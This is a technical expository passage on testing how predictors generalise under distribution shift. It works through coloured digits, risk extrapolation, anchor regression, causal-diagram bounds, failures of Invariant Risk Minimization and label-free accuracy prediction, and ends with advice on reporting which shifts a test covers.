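No transfer test covers every way environments can differ, and the result can depend entirely on which differences it covers. The coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues are a simple example. In the table, A and B are the two training environments, and in C the relation between colour and label reverses.

| Predictor | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C |
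|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Shape only | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A predictor that uses colour does better than one that ignores it when tested between A and B, but worse when tested in C. Real networks behave in much the same way. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary network on A and B together, it classified 87.4% of images correctly in those environments and 17.1% in C. A network that saw only grey versions of the images classified 73.5% correctly in A and B and 73.0% in C.

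### Mixtures and extrapolation

Testing on mixtures of A and B can't reveal the failure. If a mixture takes a share $w$ of its images from B and the rest from A, the colour predictor's error is $0.1 + 0.1w$, which lies between 10% and 20%. Even in the worst mixture, the colour predictor has a lower error than the shape predictor. Transfer risk also misses the failure, because it too is a worst case over mixtures. Training that minimises the worst error over the environments misses it as well. Arjovsky and colleagues show that such training is equivalent, under mild conditions, to minimising a weighted average of the errors.

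The colour predictor's error equals the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, so it does worse than the shape predictor once that rate exceeds 25%. The rate is 20% in environment B, but the data from A and B don't indicate whether it will exceed 25% in a future environment.

Krueger and colleagues go beyond mixtures in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) by allowing negative weights. They minimise

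$$\max_{\lambda}\ \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, this is the worst mixture. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ extends the line from A through B to environments where colour disagrees with the label more often. Reaching C requires weights of 8 on B and −7 on A, since $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$.

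| Lowest weight allowed | Weights on B and A | Colour predictor's error | Shape predictor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 20% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| −1 | 2 and −1 | 30% | 25% |
| −7 | 8 and −7 | 90% | 25% |
| −9 | 10 and −9 | 110% | 25% |

The last row is impossible, but the data don't favour any of the other rows. Someone who stops at −0.4 will choose colour and someone who continues to −0.6 will choose shape, so the choice depends on the limit, which is an assumption about future environments.

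Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more effective to penalise the variance of the errors across environments, but this also requires choosing the penalty's weight. If one adds $\beta$ times the variance to the average error, the predictor that uses shape has the lowest total only when $\beta$ is above 40.

The extrapolation to C is exact because the colour predictor's error rises in proportion to the rate of disagreement. Other errors don't follow a straight line. In the three-variable example with $s=1$, the predictor $X_1/2 + X_2/2$ has an error of 0.5 at $c=1$ and 0.455 at $c=1.1$. Extending a line through those two points to $c=-1$ gives 1.4, but the true error there is 3.5. Extrapolation also can't account for a change that appears in neither tested environment, such as thicker pen strokes.

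### Guarantees for shifts of limited size

If one is willing to assume a limit on the size of future shifts, it is possible to calculate the worst error within that limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues do this for linear models in *Anchor regression* (2018). An anchor is a variable, such as the hospital or the date, that may influence the other variables but that none of them influences. Let $A$ be the hospital and $r = Y - f(X)$ the prediction error for a patient. The method scores a predictor by

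$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}[r \mid A]^2\right]$$

The first term measures how much the errors vary within hospitals, and the second measures how far each hospital's average error is from zero. With $\gamma=1$, the sum is the ordinary mean squared error. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that each value of $\gamma$ corresponds exactly to a class of shifts. With two equally large hospitals, the score is the worst mean squared error over shifts in the same direction as the observed ones and up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large.

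Kostin and colleagues' example has two causes and two symptoms. One predictor uses all four features, and the other leaves out the unstable symptom $X_3$. If $t$, which sets the size of the shift, is −0.5 at one hospital and 0.5 at another, the predictor with all four features scores $1/3 + \gamma/36$, while the predictor without $X_3$ always scores 1/2.

| Largest shift, relative to those observed | $\gamma$ | All four features | Without $X_3$ |
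|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2.45 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.33 | 0.50 |

The full set is the better choice if future shifts will be less than about two and a half times as large as those already seen. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) notes that an anchor may influence the outcome and hidden factors directly. Unlike invariant causal prediction, anchor regression therefore doesn't need the outcome's mechanism to be free of outside influence.

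But the guarantee covers only the directions in which the training hospitals differed. Suppose a new hospital's readings of the other symptom, $X_4$, are 3 units too high. The predictor without $X_3$ seemed the safer choice, with a score of 0.50 for every $\gamma$, but its error is now 2.75, compared with 1.33 for the predictor with all four features.

A different approach is to bound the error in most new environments instead of all of them. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume, as forecast intervals do, that new environments come from the same population as the tested ones. If a predictor's error has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across that population, then with probability at least $1-\kappa$ its error in a new environment is at most

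$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}$$

If the error rate has a mean of 20% across environments and a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit is 35% for nine environments in ten and about 70% for 99 in 100. Calculating these limits requires knowing the mean and standard deviation. Li and colleagues also bound the mean from the training environments, but with five environments and 90% confidence, one term of the bound exceeds 1. The bound is then useless, because an error rate can't be higher than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 1,660 environments.

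### Bounds from a causal diagram

A causal diagram can help set an upper limit on a predictor's risk even when nobody knows how large the shifts will be. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, start with labelled data from the tested environments and a diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ in the new one. Many causal models may fit both, so the method searches for the one in which the predictor has the highest risk. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this maximum is a tight bound, meaning that no lower limit would hold for every model that fits.

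For larger problems, the method represents each mechanism with a small neural network. Mechanisms that the diagram marks as unchanged share the same network across environments. The method then adjusts the others to make the predictor perform as badly as possible while still fitting the data.

In one example, ten causes and a hidden factor determine the outcome. A reading $W$ reflects the hidden factor, but how reliably it does so changes between environments. Another feature, $Z$, copies the outcome in 90% of cases and copies $W$ in the rest.

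| Inputs | Error, tested environments | Error, one new environment | Worst error the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and $W$ | 1% and 4% | 49% | 90% |
| Ten causes | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ | 3% and 5% | 4% | about 5% |

The predictor with the best worst-case performance uses an effect of the outcome and none of its causes. It is safe because, according to the diagram, the mechanism of $Z$ stays the same, and a transfer test alone couldn't establish that.

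The search evidently stopped short of the true maximum errors, so the values it found are not fully reliable limits. Under the example's equations, $W$ could be wrong about the hidden factor every time, which would give the predictor in the first row an error of 100%. The predictor that uses $Z$ could reach 10% in an environment where $W$ always disagrees with the outcome. The ranking would stay the same.

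Jalaldoust and colleagues also applied the method to coloured digits, using a diagram that allows the assignment of colours to change. The worst-case error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for a network trained to minimise the worst error over the training environments, and 65% for Invariant Risk Minimization. It was 25% for a network trained on grey images.

Jalaldoust and colleagues then used the search for training. They created the worst environment for the current classifier, added data from it to the training set, and retrained. The classifier first learned to use colour, was then trained on data from an environment with the colours reversed, and ended with a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible. The researchers say the comparison with the other methods isn't direct, because only their method used the diagram. For ordinary photographs, someone would first have to work out which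 visual features belong in the diagram and which might change.

### Impossibility results

Both anchor regression and causal diagrams restrict what future environments can be like. Christiansen and colleagues prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) that the training data alone can't always replace such restrictions. In their counterexample, a hidden factor $H$ influences both the input $X$ and the outcome $Y$, and an intervention sets how strongly it influences $X$. If the new strength is $i$, then

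$$X = iH, \qquad Y = \beta X + kH$$

Here $\beta$ is the causal effect of $X$. Many values of $k$ are compatible with the same training distribution, so no amount of training data can determine $k$.

If $H$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the predictor $bX$ has a mean squared error of $((\beta - b)i + k)^2$. Suppose $\beta$ and $i$ are both 1. If $k=1$, the predictor $2X$ makes no errors. If $k=3$, $2X$ has a mean squared error of 4, and $4X$ makes no errors. The best predictor therefore depends on $k$, so knowing the causal effect exactly isn't enough to identify it.

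The causal predictor $\beta X$ has an error of $k^2$ whatever the strength, while any other predictor may do arbitrarily badly. But the causal predictor can still have the larger error in some cases. With $k=3$, its error is 9, compared with 4 for $2X$. Christiansen and colleagues describe two types of intervention that limit the hidden factor's influence on $X$ and make generalisation possible in a wide range of settings.

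Inputs outside the range of the training data create a separate problem. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) reports that non-linear models need strong assumptions to generalise to them. Suppose a drug's effect equals its dose for all doses up to 1, and the data include no higher doses. At a dose of 2, the effect might be 2, or it might have levelled off at 1. Both fit the data perfectly, and knowing that the dose is the only cause doesn't help to choose between them. Assuming a straight line gives a prediction of 2, but that prediction is only as reliable as the assumption.

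### Failures of Invariant Risk Minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that Invariant Risk Minimization would extrapolate where training on the worst mixture can't. It partly did on coloured digits. Their network, trained on A and B, correctly classified 70.8% of images in those environments and 66.9% in C, so it had largely stopped using colour. The network that Jalaldoust and colleagues trained by the same method had a worst-case error of 65%, so it evidently relied on colour more.

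Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method should succeed. In their model, which Xu and Jaakkola later used, the spurious features cluster around different centres in different environments. If the inputs are a linear mixture of all the features and there are more training environments than spurious features, the ideal version of the method discards the spurious ones, except in unusual cases. With as many environments as spurious features, or fewer, its best solution generally uses them.

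Two spurious features and two training hospitals are enough to show the problem. The table gives the feature centres for sick patients. The centres for healthy patients have the opposite signs, and every feature has noise of variance 1.

| Hospital | Feature $S_1$ | Feature $S_2$ | $S_1 + S_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training hospital 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New hospital | −2 | −1 | −3 |

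The sum of the features has the same relation to the disease at both training hospitals, although each feature's own relation changes. A predictor that uses only the sum therefore satisfies the invariance requirement, and it is right for 98.3% of patients at both hospitals. A predictor that uses only a stable feature with its centre at 1 would be right for 84.1%, so minimising the error favours the sum. At the new hospital, the predictor that uses the sum is right for only 1.7% of patients.

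An ordinary transfer test would also miss this. The best predictor from $S_1$ and $S_2$ at the first training hospital is right for 98.7% of patients there and 96.3% at the other. Adding a training hospital where $S_1$ is centred at 2 and $S_2$ at −1 would expose the sum, because the sum's centre there is 1. With 100 spurious features, the same protection requires 101 hospitals.

Even many environments won't help if they all vary in the same way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that the stable features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the environments don't produce distinguishable changes in the spurious ones. They warn that large changes in individual features may leave some combinations nearly unchanged, which is what happens to $S_1 + S_2$.

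A simple measure of diversity among environments is the median, over all features, of the range in each feature's correlation with the outcome. A feature's range is its highest correlation in any environment minus its lowest. On coloured digits, the range for colour is 0.2 between environments A and B and 1.6 once C is included. The median can be small even when one important shortcut varies widely, if most other features are stable, so it is better to report the range for each suspected shortcut as well.

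A predictor that uses only some of the causes can also be invariant across the tested environments and fail when a missing cause shifts, as Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) point out in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. In the example with two causes and two symptoms, the predictor that used only $X_1$ would pass a test at any group of hospitals where the average of $X_2$ is the same.

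For non-linear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features only near the training environments' centres, much like the one in Xu and Jaakkola's proof. The number of training cases needed to tell it apart from a truly invariant predictor grows exponentially with the number of spurious features.

Far from the training environments, the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one, and it is wrong for nearly 97.5% of cases or more if the spurious relations reverse strongly enough. But with five training environments and 100 spurious features, the theorem guarantees agreement with ordinary training on 99.9% of cases only when the centres have moved by roughly four times the noise's standard deviation in a typical feature. The predictor might fail sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. The result on coloured digits also suggests that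 training sometimes finds a better predictor than this one.

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to work as well as Invariant Risk Minimization if the training environments cover the possible environments well enough to prevent this failure. They show that several alternatives to Invariant Risk Minimization, including the variance penalty of Krueger and colleagues, fail in similar ways.

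### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer often has many unlabeled cases from a new environment, and several methods try to predict a model's accuracy from them. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The predicted accuracy is the share of new cases above the same threshold. Another method measures how often different models agree, and a third checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. COTT compares the model's predictions on the new cases with the true mix of labels in the validation data.

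Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that a method ordered the models perfectly. These are some of the results for the four methods that did best overall:

| New data | Confidence | Agreement | Small alterations | COTT |
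|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ (objects with new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

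The methods work well on artificial distortions, which earlier studies had mostly used, but much less consistently on natural shifts. Results on NICO++ show that a natural shift isn't always a problem. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that the new backgrounds in NICO++ mainly change the inputs rather than the relation between input and label.

The last three rows test models on the group where a spurious relation does the most harm. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, and the test images show blond men. Yu, Li and colleagues think the models are confidently wrong about such cases. To check whether testing on a subgroup caused the problem, they tested five of the methods separately on each category of PACS, a dataset without such a strong spurious relation. The average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their explanation.

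COTT wasn't among the five methods in that check, so its strongly negative results may have another cause. If nearly every test image shows blond hair, an accurate model will predict "blond" almost every time. Its predictions will then differ greatly from the validation labels, and COTT will wrongly give the model a low score.

Coloured digits show why no method can solve the problem completely. A classifier trained on equal numbers of images from A and B that learned to use only colour is about 85% confident in every prediction. It is just as confident in C, so a method that estimates accuracy from average confidence would predict about 85% there, but the true accuracy is 10%.

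The unlabelled images do show that C differs from A and B. Colour and shape point to the same label in 70% of images in A, 65% in B and only 30% in C. But they would also point to the same label in 30% of images if colour still agreed with the label in 90% of images and shape agreed in only 25%. Unlabelled images can't distinguish that case from C, even though the colour classifier would be right for 90% of images in that case and only 10% in C. Labelling 20 images would usually show which case holds, since the classifier would get about 18 right in one and about two in the other.

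### Reporting the shifts that a test covers

A transfer error is easier to use if the report describes the shifts behind it. The following details matter most:

- **The strength of each suspected shortcut in every environment.** If possible, the report should also give the point at which the verdict changes, which is 25% for the coloured digits.
- **What stayed the same.** This includes equipment and diagnostic rules that every tested hospital shared.
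- **The range of inputs.** A test on adults aged 20 to 60 gives little information about children, even if the predictor uses only causes.
- **How the environments differed from each other.** Ten hospitals that differ only in their scanners provide less information about other shifts than a few that also differ in their patients and laboratory equipment.
- **The assumptions behind any worst-case figure.** These include the lowest weight in an extrapolation, the value of $\gamma$ in anchor regression, or the diagram and the mechanisms it allows to change. It helps to give the result for several plausible values, as in the tables above, so that readers can see where the preferred predictor changes.
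- **The source of any accuracy predicted without labels.** The report should name the method and say whether anyone has checked it against labelled cases from a similar kind of shift.

A useful summary of the test between A and B would be: "The colour predictor had the lower error in both environments, where colour disagreed with 10% and 20% of labels. The shape predictor would be better above 25% disagreement, but we did not test any environment in that range."
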